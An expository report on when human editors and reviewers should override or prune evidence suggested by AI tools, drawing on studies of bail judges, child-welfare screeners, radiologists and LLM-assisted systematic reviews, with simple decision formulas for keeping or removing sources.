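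Weak judges also overreacted to recent cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct among those they released. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. An editor who has just found an invented citation may similarly start deleting sound sources that resemble it.

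### How call screeners caught wrong scores

The most encouraging field study is of a risk-scoring tool that malfunctioned at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool, introduced in August 2016, predicted whether a child would be removed from home or become the subject of another call, and showed screeners a single score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

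*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that the tool miscalculated some of its inputs for a time. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Most scores were equal or close to the correct ones, but some were far enough off to add or remove the mandatory label. Screeners followed the tool less often when its score was wrong, even when that meant asking a supervisor.

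The screeners could do this because they had two sources of information. They had heard the caller's account, which the tool did not use, and they could open the county's records on the family, including earlier welfare cases and criminal history. The tool drew on those records too, but through faulty queries. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* identifies the screeners' access to the correct entries as important. If the county had tried to save time by showing screeners only the score, it would have removed this check.

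The screeners' advantage therefore came partly from having another way to get the same facts. This kind of private information differs from knowing about a broken leg, and it is more common in editing. A citation tool may work from an abstract or a badly converted PDF, while the editor can open the paper.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with the score the tool should have displayed, not with what later happened to the child. They show that the screeners resisted faulty scores, but not that the screeners would have improved on a working tool. The screeners may not even have noticed the faults, since someone who relied mainly on the call would also depart from a score more often when it was wrong. Still, they were not simply ignoring the tool, because their decisions changed markedly after it was introduced.

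### Extra information and the weight of the AI's opinion

In most field studies, it is hard to tell whether people made bad overrides because they had no extra information or because they misjudged the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, separated these explanations in an experiment with professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

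The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, so they did have useful information that the AI lacked. But they combined it badly with the AI's predictions, which did not improve their accuracy on average. According to the paper, they gave the predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

An invented example shows why independence matters. Suppose one patient in five has a certain lung condition, which makes the odds 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with the condition, so the odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. The AI then reports signs of the condition, and its report, taken alone, is also three times as common in patients who have it. A radiologist who treats the report as independent evidence multiplies by three again and reaches odds of 9 to 4, or 69%.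 But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, its report adds nothing, and the probability is still 43%.

Now suppose the AI suggests nothing, and the radiologist reads in the patient's notes about a symptom that is also three times as common with the condition as without it. If the symptom is unrelated to how visible the shadow is, it is correct to multiply by three again, which gives 69%.

The same mistake can make people too stubborn when they disagree with the AI. If the AI has taken account of everything in the image and reads images better than the radiologist, the radiologist's own impression of the image deserves little extra weight, though the clinical history still deserves full weight. A radiologist who thinks "I looked at it and the AI looked at it, and we disagree" is treating two readings of largely the same evidence as if they were independent opinions.

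If an AI tool judged from an abstract that a paper supports a claim, an editor who agrees after reading only the abstract adds little confirmation. Reading the methods section gives the editor new evidence, whether or not it supports the AI's judgment.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They reach this conclusion even though the radiologists had valuable information of their own. Another option is to give that information to the AI. In the Nigerian clinics, the language model's advice improved somewhat when the researchers gave it the physician's fuller description of the patient's symptoms.

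### Do people and AI do better together?

The X-ray result was not unusual for its time. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

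The average includes both gains and losses. Adding the AI improved performance when people were better than it at the task, but adding people reduced performance when the AI was better. People who are good at a task are probably also good at spotting the AI's mistakes, while people who are worse than the AI often can't tell which of their disagreements with it are justified. Combinations also showed losses in tasks that involved making a decision, but did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

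An editor's choice to keep or delete a source is the kind of decision that went badly in these experiments. Rewriting a sentence to match its source is closer to creation and may be a better use of the editor's knowledge.

The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before any current model existed. The X-ray study also predates these models, because its 2026 version reanalyses an experiment that the researchers had already reported in June 2023. Today's models are much stronger, so the AI will outperform humans in more tasks. If the pattern in the meta-analysis still holds, human overrides will do harm in more tasks than before, unless people override only when they have information that the AI lacked.

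Newer language models can explain their reasoning and answer questions, which may help people find mistakes. They can also search for recent facts and read long case notes, so people have less information that the AI lacks than they did in 2023.

### Retractions, mislabelled data and ambiguous terms

These studies suggest three conditions for overriding a system that is usually right: the person has information that the system did not have or use, the information bears on this particular case, and exceptions of this kind have proved right in the past. The broken leg meets all three conditions, while the hiring managers' exceptions fail at least the last.

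An editor can usually settle whether a source supports a claim by reading the source. Managers and judges cannot look up whether an applicant will stay for a year or a defendant will appear in court, so even an excellent judge of character will sometimes be wrong. The finding that people see too many exceptions comes largely from predictions like these. It may apply less to editors who check the source, though it probably applies in full to those who delete evidence on instinct.

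An editor may remember that a paper the AI cited has been retracted. This is the closest thing in editing to a "broken leg", a decisive fact that a model's data doesn't include. The AI's copy of the paper may predate the retraction notice, and a retraction for invented data destroys the paper's value as evidence for its findings. But the editor may be confusing two papers by the same team, so they should look up the notice, which takes a minute, before deleting anything.

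The retraction notice also gives a reason, and some reasons don't affect the claim. A journal may retract a paper because it had already appeared elsewhere. The finding may still stand, and the editor can cite the original. If the sentence is about the scandal, the retracted paper may be the right source, as long as the text mentions the retraction.

Suppose an editor knows that some images in a widely used medical dataset are labelled with the wrong diagnosis, and the AI cites a paper that used the dataset. Like the Allegheny screeners, the editor has a correct view of records that the system received only in a faulty form. Whether the error matters depends on the claim. It could make a figure for how accurately a program diagnoses the disease unreliable without affecting a statement about how many images hospitals collected. The paper may also have used a corrected release of the data.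 An editor who deletes every paper that mentions the dataset gives too much weight to a fact that is true and looks important but often doesn't affect the claim, as the judges did with an out-of-state address.

Some words mean different things in different fields. In laboratory work, the "analytical sensitivity" of a test is the smallest amount of a substance it can detect. In a clinic, "sensitivity" usually means the share of people with a disease whom the test correctly identifies. An AI tool might cite a paper on analytical sensitivity to support a claim about clinical sensitivity. An experienced editor will see the problem at once and would be right to delete the source, because a test that detects tiny amounts of a virus can still miss many patients if nurses take the swabs badly.

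This is the weakest of the three grounds, though. A large language model was very probably trained on both definitions, so the editor can't assume it lacked the information. It may have inferred the intended meaning from the rest of the paper. The editor should find the sentence where the paper defines the term or describes how the researchers measured it. If the paper reports both quantities, the source may be sound and the editor's expertise may be misleading.

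The condition about past exceptions is the hardest to meet, because few people record how their exceptions turned out. Even with records, measuring one person's skill can take a lot of data. Judges in the bail study averaged about 610 cases each, or roughly 110 overrides at an override rate of 18%, but the estimates for single judges were generally too imprecise to identify who was good. An editor who remembers a few dozen successful deletions knows very little about their own skill, especially since nobody usually tells them about the good sources they removed.

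Checking deletions by reason would give results faster than checking them by editor, because a publisher could pool the deletions of all its editors. It could then check a sample of those marked "retracted", "wrong data" or "different meaning", along with those marked "seems weak". This is possible because a deleted source can still be read, whereas no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. With enough records, statistical tests can also show whether the editors are adding any information. If nearly all the deletions for retraction prove right and half of those for seeming weak prove wrong, a new editor with no record would know which reasons to act on and which to check first.

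## When does removing suggested evidence help, and when does it discard valid support?

Removing suggested evidence helps when the bad items removed would have done more harm than losing the good ones does. The same level of editing skill can therefore improve the output of a weak AI tool but damage the output of a strong one. Sources can also be linked, so deleting one can change how useful the others are.

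### One editor and two AI tools

The effect of pruning depends on the share of suggestions that are valid (*p*), the editor's retention rate (*s*) and the editor's catch rate (*t*). The editor keeps a share *s* of the valid items and a share 1 − *t* of the bad ones. Precision, the share of the remaining items that are valid, is then:

Precision after pruning = *ps* ÷ [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)]

The editor also loses a share 1 − *s* of the valid support.

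Suppose an editor keeps 85% of valid sources and removes 70% of bad ones (*s* = 0.85, *t* = 0.70). The table shows the average result when this editor reviews 100 sources from an older tool and 100 from a newer one.

| | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Valid sources before pruning | 60 | 95 |
| Bad sources removed | 28 | 3.5 |
| Good sources removed | 9 | 14.25 |
| Precision after pruning | 81% | 98% |
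| Correct decisions by the editor | 79 | 84.25 |

The editor removes about three bad sources for each good one with the older tool, but about four good sources for each bad one with the newer tool.

Precision rises in both cases, so an editor can't use it to detect the problem. It rises whenever *s* is greater than 1 − *t*, which means the editor keeps a larger share of the good sources than of the bad ones. An editor who kept only 10% of the good sources and 5% of the bad ones would still raise precision.

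If both mistakes cost the same, pruning breaks even when the editor removes equal numbers of good and bad sources:

*p* = *t* ÷ (*t* + 1 − *s*) = 0.70 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.82

This editor therefore helps when fewer than 82% of the tool's suggestions are valid and does harm when more are. If the costs differ, let *C*keep be the cost of keeping a bad item and *C*remove the cost of removing a good one. The break-even point is then:

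*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = [*t* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × [*C*keep ÷ *C*remove]

If keeping a bad source does five times as much harm as removing a good one, the break-even point rises to about 96%, and pruning the newer tool's list starts to do slightly more good than harm.

Comparing accuracy leads to the same result. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove that sending cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on those cases than the model. Their model predicted whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. They calculated that a reviewer would need to be right 93.05% of the time to improve on it. When they varied the reviewer's assumed accuracy, review went from harming to helping between 90% and 95%. The editor in the table judges 79 of the older tool's sources correctly, compared with 60 if every source stays.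 With the newer tool, the editor judges 84 correctly, but keeping every source would be correct for 95.

People reviewing an AI lie detector did much the same. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were true after seeing an AI's verdict. The researchers made up the verdicts so that the AI was right 54% of the time for some people and 89% for others. They measured performance as the chance of rating a random true statement as more truthful than a random lie. People's changes raised this from 0.54 to 0.57 with the weak AI, a difference that could be chance, but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.76 with the strong one. People are poor at spotting lies, and these participants had nothing to check the statements against, so an editor who can open a source should do better.

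Reviewing also takes time, which the break-even formula leaves out. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the rule that an item is worth reviewing only if *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the probability that the item is right, *r* is the probability that it is still wrong after review, *c* is the cost of reviewing it and *L* is the cost of an error. If 3% of items are still wrong after review and an error costs 50 times as much as a review, items that are less than 95% likely to be right are worth reviewing. If an error costs only five times as much, the cut-off falls to 77%.

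### When bad sources become rare

The comparison of the two tools assumes that *s* and *t* stay the same as the AI improves, but people often behave differently when what they are looking for is rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in pictures of white blood cells. When 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, and the students knew this, they missed an average of 51.1% of those pictures. Majority votes among seven students did even worse, because voting amplifies a mistake that most people make.

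*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 publications on visual searches. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not clearly change. Small studies found larger increases in reluctance, so the average increase may be too high.

If editors react the same way, they will catch fewer bad sources but also delete fewer good ones. Under the standard model of such decisions, if an editor caught 45% of bad sources instead of 70% but could still tell good from bad equally well, the share of good sources kept would rise from 85% to about 95%. With the newer tool, the editor would remove about two bad sources and four good ones. If removing a good source is as harmful as keeping a bad one, pruning would still do net harm, but much less than before.

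The shift can also go the other way. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes research in which people became readier to report a target as it grew rarer. When people don't know how common the target is, the direction of the shift can depend on whether they are told after each decision if they were right. Editors seldom get such feedback, so some may start to treat borderline sources as bad when the clearly bad ones disappear. Anyone who relies on an editor's measured *s* and *t* should therefore measure them again when the tool changes.

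A more accurate tool can also give editors more bad sources if it suggests more sources in total. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

### When to remove a single source

Let *q* be the probability that a particular source is valid, given everything the editor knows. Keeping the source has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *C*keep, and removing it has an expected cost of *q* × *C*remove. The editor should remove it if:

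*q* < *C*keep ÷ (*C*keep + *C*remove)

This is a standard rule for choosing between two actions when one mistake is worse than the other. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the general version. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to donated kidneys, which a hospital system can offer in or out of the usual waiting-list order. In the paper's main example, wrongly keeping a kidney in order is treated as twice as bad as wrongly moving it out of order, so the kidney stays in order only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

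Editors can rarely put numbers on these harms, but they may be able to say how sure of a source they would need to be before keeping it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. This implies he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an editor who would keep a source only if at least 75% sure of it considers keeping a bad source three times as harmful as losing a good one.

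A fabricated source in a clinical guideline can cause doctors to treat patients based on research that doesn't exist, while removing a genuine source may only mean that the editor has to find another. In an exploratory search, deleting a lead might lose the best idea in the project, while following a bad one wastes a few minutes. The next table uses invented losses for these cases. The last two columns assume that the editor can also run a check that always gives the right answer but adds a loss of 0.5.

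| | Cost of keeping a bad source | Cost of removing a good source | Remove below, if no check is possible | Remove below, if a check costs 0.5 | Keep above, if a check costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | 19 | 1 | 95% | 50% | 97% |
| Equal costs | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Exploratory search | 1 | 4 | 20% | 12.5% | 50% |

An editor who is 70% sure of a source and has not checked it should remove it from the guideline but keep it in the exploratory search.

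Adding a check creates two thresholds instead of one. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) proposes accepting the clearest cases, rejecting the worst and sending the uncertain ones to people. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) shows that no range is worth checking if a check costs too much. This happens in the equal-cost row, where a check costs as much as deciding by coin flip does on average.

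How much an editor's doubt about a source should lower *q* depends on how good the tool is. About 80% of the sources that this editor wants to delete from the newer tool's list are valid, compared with about 24% for the older tool. A source this editor doubts should therefore stay in an exploratory search that uses the newer tool. In a guideline, it falls in the range worth checking. Checking a suspected fabrication is usually quick because the editor can search for the title.

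### When sources depend on one another

So far, we have assumed that removing two good sources loses twice as much as removing one. This assumption is often wrong, because sources can repeat each other or support a claim only when combined.

A source that only repeats another adds no support, just as the AI added none when it responded to the same shadow as the radiologist. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and a scientific paper raises its probability to 80%. A news story repeating the paper's result leaves the probability at 80%, so deleting the story changes nothing. A second, independent study of equal strength would raise it to 94%, and deleting that study would lower it back to 80%. Both deletions reduce the retention rate by the same amount.

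An editor can safely delete one of two duplicate sources but not both. If two editors prune a list of sources separately, each may delete the copy that the other meant to keep. They need to look at the sources for a claim as a group, not one at a time.

#### Two papers that use the same data

Two papers can be more than duplicates but less than independent. Suppose a dataset has an 80% chance of being sound and each of two papers analyses it correctly with a probability of 90%. Each paper then has a 72% chance of being reliable. If the papers had used separate datasets of the same quality, the chance that at least one was reliable would be 92%. Because they share a dataset, a formula for shared premises from Tammet, Järv and Draheim's *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies:

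Chance that at least one is reliable = *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *c*₁*c*₂ ÷ *d* = 0.72 + 0.72 − 0.5184 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 79%

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the chances for each paper, and *d* is the chance that the dataset is sound. Even with hundreds of papers, the result could not exceed 80%.

In May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published studies that used patient data from the same small company, Surgisphere. The data proved unreliable, and both journals retracted the papers. An editor who removed only one of the studies would have kept another with the same problem.

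If there is no reason to doubt the data, the editor should usually keep both papers and mention that they share a dataset. The second analysis still protects against a mistake in the first.

#### Premises that work only together

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, give the example of a question about where the founder of the Cedar Museum was born. One passage says that Mara Lin founded the museum, and another says that she was born in Bellhaven. An editor who checks each passage separately against the sentence "The museum's founder was born in Bellhaven" will find that neither supports it alone. If the editor deletes both, the sentence loses all its evidence, even though the passages together support it.

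The effect of a given retention rate depends on how many of its sources a claim needs. If an editor keeps each valid source with a probability of 85%, independently of the others, a claim that needs two sources keeps both 72% of the time, and a claim that needs four keeps all of them only 52% of the time. But if either of two sources would be enough, at least one remains 98% of the time.

Meng and colleagues used MuSiQue, a set of 2,417 questions that require linking facts from several passages. For 81% of the questions, there was only one route to the answer, so deleting one necessary passage would leave the answer unsupported. MuSiQue's questions were designed this way, and ordinary claims probably have more backup evidence.

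Even the official list of supporting passages can be incomplete. Reviewers in the same study examined 960 correct answers whose supporting passages didn't match the lists for their questions. For 178 of them, passages that the AI had seen formed another complete chain of support. An editor who deleted such passages because they weren't on the official list would discard valid support.

When an editor removes a necessary premise, the claim has to change too. Meng and colleagues deleted evidence in 300 test cases to see whether four AI agents would change or withdraw their answers. The agents did so in only 63% to 75% of cases. They used a small model that is now old, but an editor who asks an AI to revise a text after a deletion should still check that the unsupported claim is gone.

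#### Counter-evidence

An AI tool might find ten equally good trials of a drug, six in favour and four against. If each favourable trial doubles the odds that the drug works and each unfavourable one halves them, the ten trials together raise even odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If an editor then deletes the four unfavourable trials because they don't support the sentence "The drug works", the remaining six would raise the odds to 64 to 1, or 98%, although nobody has learned anything new about the drug.

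Each deletion seems correct by itself, and a scoring system that checks only whether a source supports its sentence would count all four as good catches. The editor's catch rate would rise as the report became more biased. A better fix is to rewrite the sentence to say that the trials disagree, which the ten trials together support.

### Is the source false, or just not needed?

Editors delete sources for different reasons, and only some of these mean the AI was wrong. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to correct the citations in 1,200 answers by four language models. Annotators could delete a citation for three reasons and add one for three others.

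| Action | Reason | Meaning | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Misleading | The source is irrelevant | 6.9% |
| Delete | Substandard | The source is relevant, but a more helpful one is available | 1.3% |
| Delete | Redundant | The source is relevant, but other citations are enough | 4.5% |
| Add | Evidence | The statement lacks some of the support it needs | 11.3% |
| Add | Refinement | A better source should replace a substandard one | 1.4% |
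| Add | Credibility | The statement has enough support, but another source would strengthen it | 6.7% |
| Keep | | The citation needs no change | 67.8% |

For example, a film script might correctly explain inertia, but a physics book would be a better source. Deleting the script as "substandard" makes sense only if the editor also adds the book. Deleting it as "misleading" would wrongly suggest that the script doesn't support the statement.

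Almost half of the deletions (5.8 of 12.7 percentage points) removed relevant sources. If we counted all of these as lost support, the annotators' retention rate would be about 92%, even though they were following the guidelines. A fair score for an editor should distinguish valid sources that were necessary to support the claim from those that weren't.

"Redundant" and "credibility" overlap, since both apply to an extra source for a statement that already has enough support. One editor may delete a source that another would have added. The right choice depends on the reader, who may want a short list or may want a second source when the first is behind a paywall.

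Annotators added citations more often than they deleted them, so an editor who can only delete can't fix the most common problem. Xu and colleagues also estimated that problems that called for adding a source lowered the annotators' ratings more than the corresponding problems that called for deleting one. This suggests that removing a needed source often lowers citation quality more than leaving a surplus one, but the ratings didn't measure the harm that a false source might do in a guideline.

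None of the three reasons for deletion fits a source that supports only part of a statement. Xu and colleagues discuss a sentence that says a network hub repeats everything it receives while a switch can direct traffic. The cited passage supports only the part about the hub. Deleting the citation would leave the whole sentence unsupported, but keeping it at the end might make readers think it covers the switch too. An editor can move the citation to the part it supports and find another source for the rest.

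### Setting sources aside instead of deleting them

Editors can mark down valid but weak evidence instead of deleting it, by moving it lower in the list or adding a note such as "small study" or "same data as the previous source". They should delete a fabricated source, because no label would make it useful.

Editors can also move a doubtful source to a separate list, with the reason, so that someone can restore it later. If a colleague restores half of the good sources and none of the bad ones, the average harm from removing a good source falls by about half. For the editor in the earlier example, if removing a good source and keeping a bad one would otherwise be equally harmful, the break-even point rises from 82% to 90%. This lets an editor remove more sources without doing net harm, but only if someone checks the list.

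When time is short, the colleague should start with the sources where a check is expected to help most. Yu and colleagues prove that this is the best use of a limited number of reviews. These sources are not always the most uncertain ones. A source that is probably bad but would be the only evidence for an important warning may deserve a check before five uncertain duplicates.

Editors especially need a way to undo removals because they are less likely to hear about mistaken ones. Any reader who follows a link to a bad source can complain, but readers see no sign that a good source was deleted unless it was the only one for its claim, so usually only someone who already knows the source will notice that it is missing. With the newer tool, readers could find the one or two bad sources the editor left in, but they would probably never learn of the 14 good ones the editor took out.

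This lopsided feedback may make editors stricter over time. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer, when people are usually too reluctant to report rare targets. An editor who hears only about bad sources that got through could react the same way and delete more good sources, and nobody would complain about those deletions.

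## What happens when experts curate AI-suggested evidence in practice?

When an AI tool searches widely for evidence, experts mostly remove items that don't belong, but when it drafts a short list, they mostly correct details and add what is missing. Few studies have checked whether the items experts rejected were sound. The best research on expert curation comes from systematic reviews, which try to find and summarise every study on a question. There is much less research on annotation and citations.

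### Human screeners miss eligible studies

In a systematic review, people first screen titles and abstracts against a list of criteria. They then read the remaining papers in full and extract data from those that qualify. Usually two people do each step separately and then settle their disagreements. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* cites estimates that each reviewer spends 0.9 minutes screening an abstract, 7 minutes screening a full paper and 53 minutes extracting its data.

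*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compared a language-model system called otto-SR with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 citations from five reviews. Otto-SR found 96.7% of the eligible studies, and the researchers found 81.7%. Both correctly excluded about 98% of the rest. They were scored against the decisions the original reviewers had made after reading the full papers, so if those reviewers had wrongly left out a study, otto-SR was marked wrong for including it.

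The researchers then ran the system on 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Two people reviewed every discrepancy, so the total does not depend on the AI's judgment alone. With the new data, results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. However, the researchers were also updating the reviews, so some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches.

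Language models still select so many ineligible papers that pruning their suggestions is worthwhile. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, the best model found every relevant paper in a test set of 800 records, while the best human found 77.5%. But eligible papers are much rarer in real search results. On 119,695 such records, only 0.4% to 9.6% of the papers that the leading models selected were eligible, so even in the best case, a reviewer had to remove about nine papers for each one worth keeping.

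### When people and the AI disagree about a paper

In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) had two people and GPT-5 screen the same 251 full papers on three orthopaedics topics. A senior author settled every disagreement.

The two people disagreed about seven papers, and GPT-5 matched the senior author's verdict on all seven. On another seven papers, the two people agreed with each other but not with GPT-5.

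| Disagreement | GPT-5 was right | The two people were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 excluded a paper that the people included | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5 included a paper that the people excluded | 1 | 1 |

In the seven disagreements, always overriding GPT-5 would have caused four errors and always following it would have caused three, which is effectively a tie with so few cases. Rechecking the disagreements helped because each one revealed a mistake by either GPT-5 or the human reviewers. One recheck recovered an eligible study of ankle replacements that both reviewers had rejected.

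GPT-5's two wrong exclusions were easy to check by opening the papers. The stated reasons were that one paper lacked information confirming that the patients were children, and that the other lacked infection results at five years.

The senior author did not examine papers that all three reviewers agreed on, so any mistake they shared went unnoticed. GPT-5 had also screened the titles and abstracts earlier, so the two human reviewers never saw any eligible study it dropped at that stage.

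Human judgement did better against an older kind of AI. In its 2026 *Literature horizon scan for new scientific data on plants, microorganisms and animals*, the European Food Safety Authority used a classifier trained on 4,472 references from its earlier reports. One person and the classifier screened each title and abstract, and another reviewer checked the 97 disagreements. The table below combines the report's counts from three searches.

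| Disagreement | Cases | Additional reviewer agreed with the person | Additional reviewer agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI selected the record, the person rejected it | 58 | 54 | 4 |
| The person selected the record, the AI rejected it | 39 | 20 | 19 |

When the people rejected a record that the AI had selected, they were right 93% of the time. When they selected a record that the AI had rejected, they were right only about half the time, but those 20 records included five that proved relevant on a full reading. The reviewers settled disagreements through discussion, which may have favoured the people because only they could defend their choices.

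Some disagreements come from ambiguous criteria rather than a mistake by either side. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues examined why language models and experts reached different decisions in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026). The models gave too much weight to keywords and sometimes misjudged a paper's topic, but the review's criteria also contained terms with unclear boundaries. When a criterion is ambiguous, reviewers need to rewrite it before anyone can say whether an override was right.

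### Checking what the AI excluded

Some review teams let a language model propose which papers to exclude, then check only some of those exclusions. In this setup, overriding the AI means bringing a paper back into the review.

In *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes*, Claude Sonnet 5 excluded 339 of 436 records. Two authors later re-screened a random 100 of the excluded records and found that two were eligible. At that rate, about five of the 239 unchecked records would also be eligible, although the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

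In *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*, Claude proposed keeping 24 records and excluding 663. The reviewers re-screened a random sample of 66 exclusions and agreed with all of them. This is reassuring but not conclusive. Even if 28 of the 663 exclusions had been wrong, which is more than the number of records Claude proposed keeping, a sample of 66 would have missed all 28 about one time in 20.

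*Operative Indications for Lateral Compression Type 1 Pelvic Ring Injuries* reports that a single reviewer checked all 77 exclusions ChatGPT proposed on the basis of abstracts. ChatGPT gave a reason and supporting text for each, and the reviewer confirmed them all. Every exclusion may have been sound, but the stated reasons may also have swayed the reviewer. Nobody recorded an independent judgement first, so we can't tell how much the reasons influenced the decisions.

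At the earlier title-screening stage, reviewers accepted 297 of ChatGPT's 304 proposed exclusions. They kept three of the other seven as background reading and reclassified four as registry or protocol records, but none of the seven was an eligible study. An editor who keeps a paper for a different purpose has not necessarily caught an error.

### Extracting data from the papers

Once reviewers have chosen the studies, they copy out details such as the number of patients, the treatment and the results. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this within six ongoing reviews. Either a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified them, or people did all the work.

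The preprint *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* covers 9,341 data elements from 63 studies. The AI-assisted method and the comparison method agreed on 77.2% of them, and adjudicators examined the results without knowing which method had produced which answer. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* reports that the AI-assisted method in that study was 91.0% accurate.

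If both figures cover the same data, the AI-assisted method was wrong for at most 9% of the elements, although the methods disagreed on almost 23%. For the remaining 14% or so, the AI-assisted answer was right and people working without AI recorded something different. Some of those differences may have been harmless, such as an extra detail, but an editor who changed the AI-assisted data to match the human version would have spoiled many correct entries.

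The otto-SR study found a similar result. Its system extracted 93.1% of 4,495 data points correctly, compared with 79.7% for the human researchers. The reference judgement was stronger than in the screening test because adjudicators re-examined the original reviews' data without knowing its source.

Experts can fix many of the AI's faults by adding missing information. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* found that most of the faults in extractions by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were partly correct answers that left out a minor detail, such as the range around an average, which a person can fill in from the source paper. The models also sometimes attached a surgical technique to the wrong operation, an error that a person has to correct.

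Results were worse in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics. On average, 72.9% of the AI-assisted extractions were accurate, 13.4% were incorrect, and 13.2% were incomplete or missing. For cost data, 25.4% were incorrect. Deleting every incorrect value would have left new gaps in the data without fixing the incomplete or missing extractions, which were about half of the problem.

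### Annotating genetics papers

Curators of scientific databases turn papers into structured records that a computer can search. Bouzinier and Etin (2026) tested a format for such records in *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence*. Each record contains at least one claim, a short phrase from the paper with its page number, and labels for features such as the research method and the finding's credibility.

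A geneticist annotated four papers by hand. Claude then drafted annotations for two others, using those four as examples, and one of the authors reviewed the drafts claim by claim.

| Paper | Items drafted | Approved unchanged | Approved with flags | Edited | Rejected | Added by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene variants and Crohn's disease | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Genetic risk score for heart disease | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

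The reviewer found no item that misrepresented its source. Most edits changed labels. For example, the reviewer had to distinguish a targeted attempt to replicate a result from a new scan of the whole genome. The claim was accurate, but the wrong label could have misled readers about how strong the evidence was.

The two additions mattered more. The heart-disease paper's main finding was that a score combining three others predicted disease better than any of the three alone, but the draft omitted it. The draft for the other paper left out a cited drug trial that supported the paper's case for a new treatment. Claude had captured claims that the papers stated directly but missed these two, which required connecting different parts of a paper. An editor who could only delete items would have approved nine faithful ones, and one paper's main finding would still have been missing.

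This test is very small. It covers two papers and has one reviewer, who knew the format well but was not a geneticist and did not assess the science. The reviewer also worked with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had drafted one of the annotations, so the review may repeat oversights from that draft. By the reviewer's standard, the retention rate was 100%. The catch rate is undefined because the reviewer judged no item invalid.

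### Flagging irrelevant references

CitePrism is a prototype that flags doubtful references in a manuscript for an editor to inspect. It combines a language model's rating of each reference's relevance with a measure of how similar the reference's abstract is to the manuscript's. In *CitePrism*, Mahesh, Gowda and colleagues (2026) tried it on one pavement-engineering manuscript with 104 references, 21 of which human annotators had labelled irrelevant.

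CitePrism flagged all 21 irrelevant references, along with 29 of the 83 relevant ones. An editor who deleted every flagged reference would have been right about 75 of the 104, fewer than the 83 they would have gotten right by leaving the list alone. The flags are therefore useful only to an editor who inspects the flagged references and keeps more than half of them.

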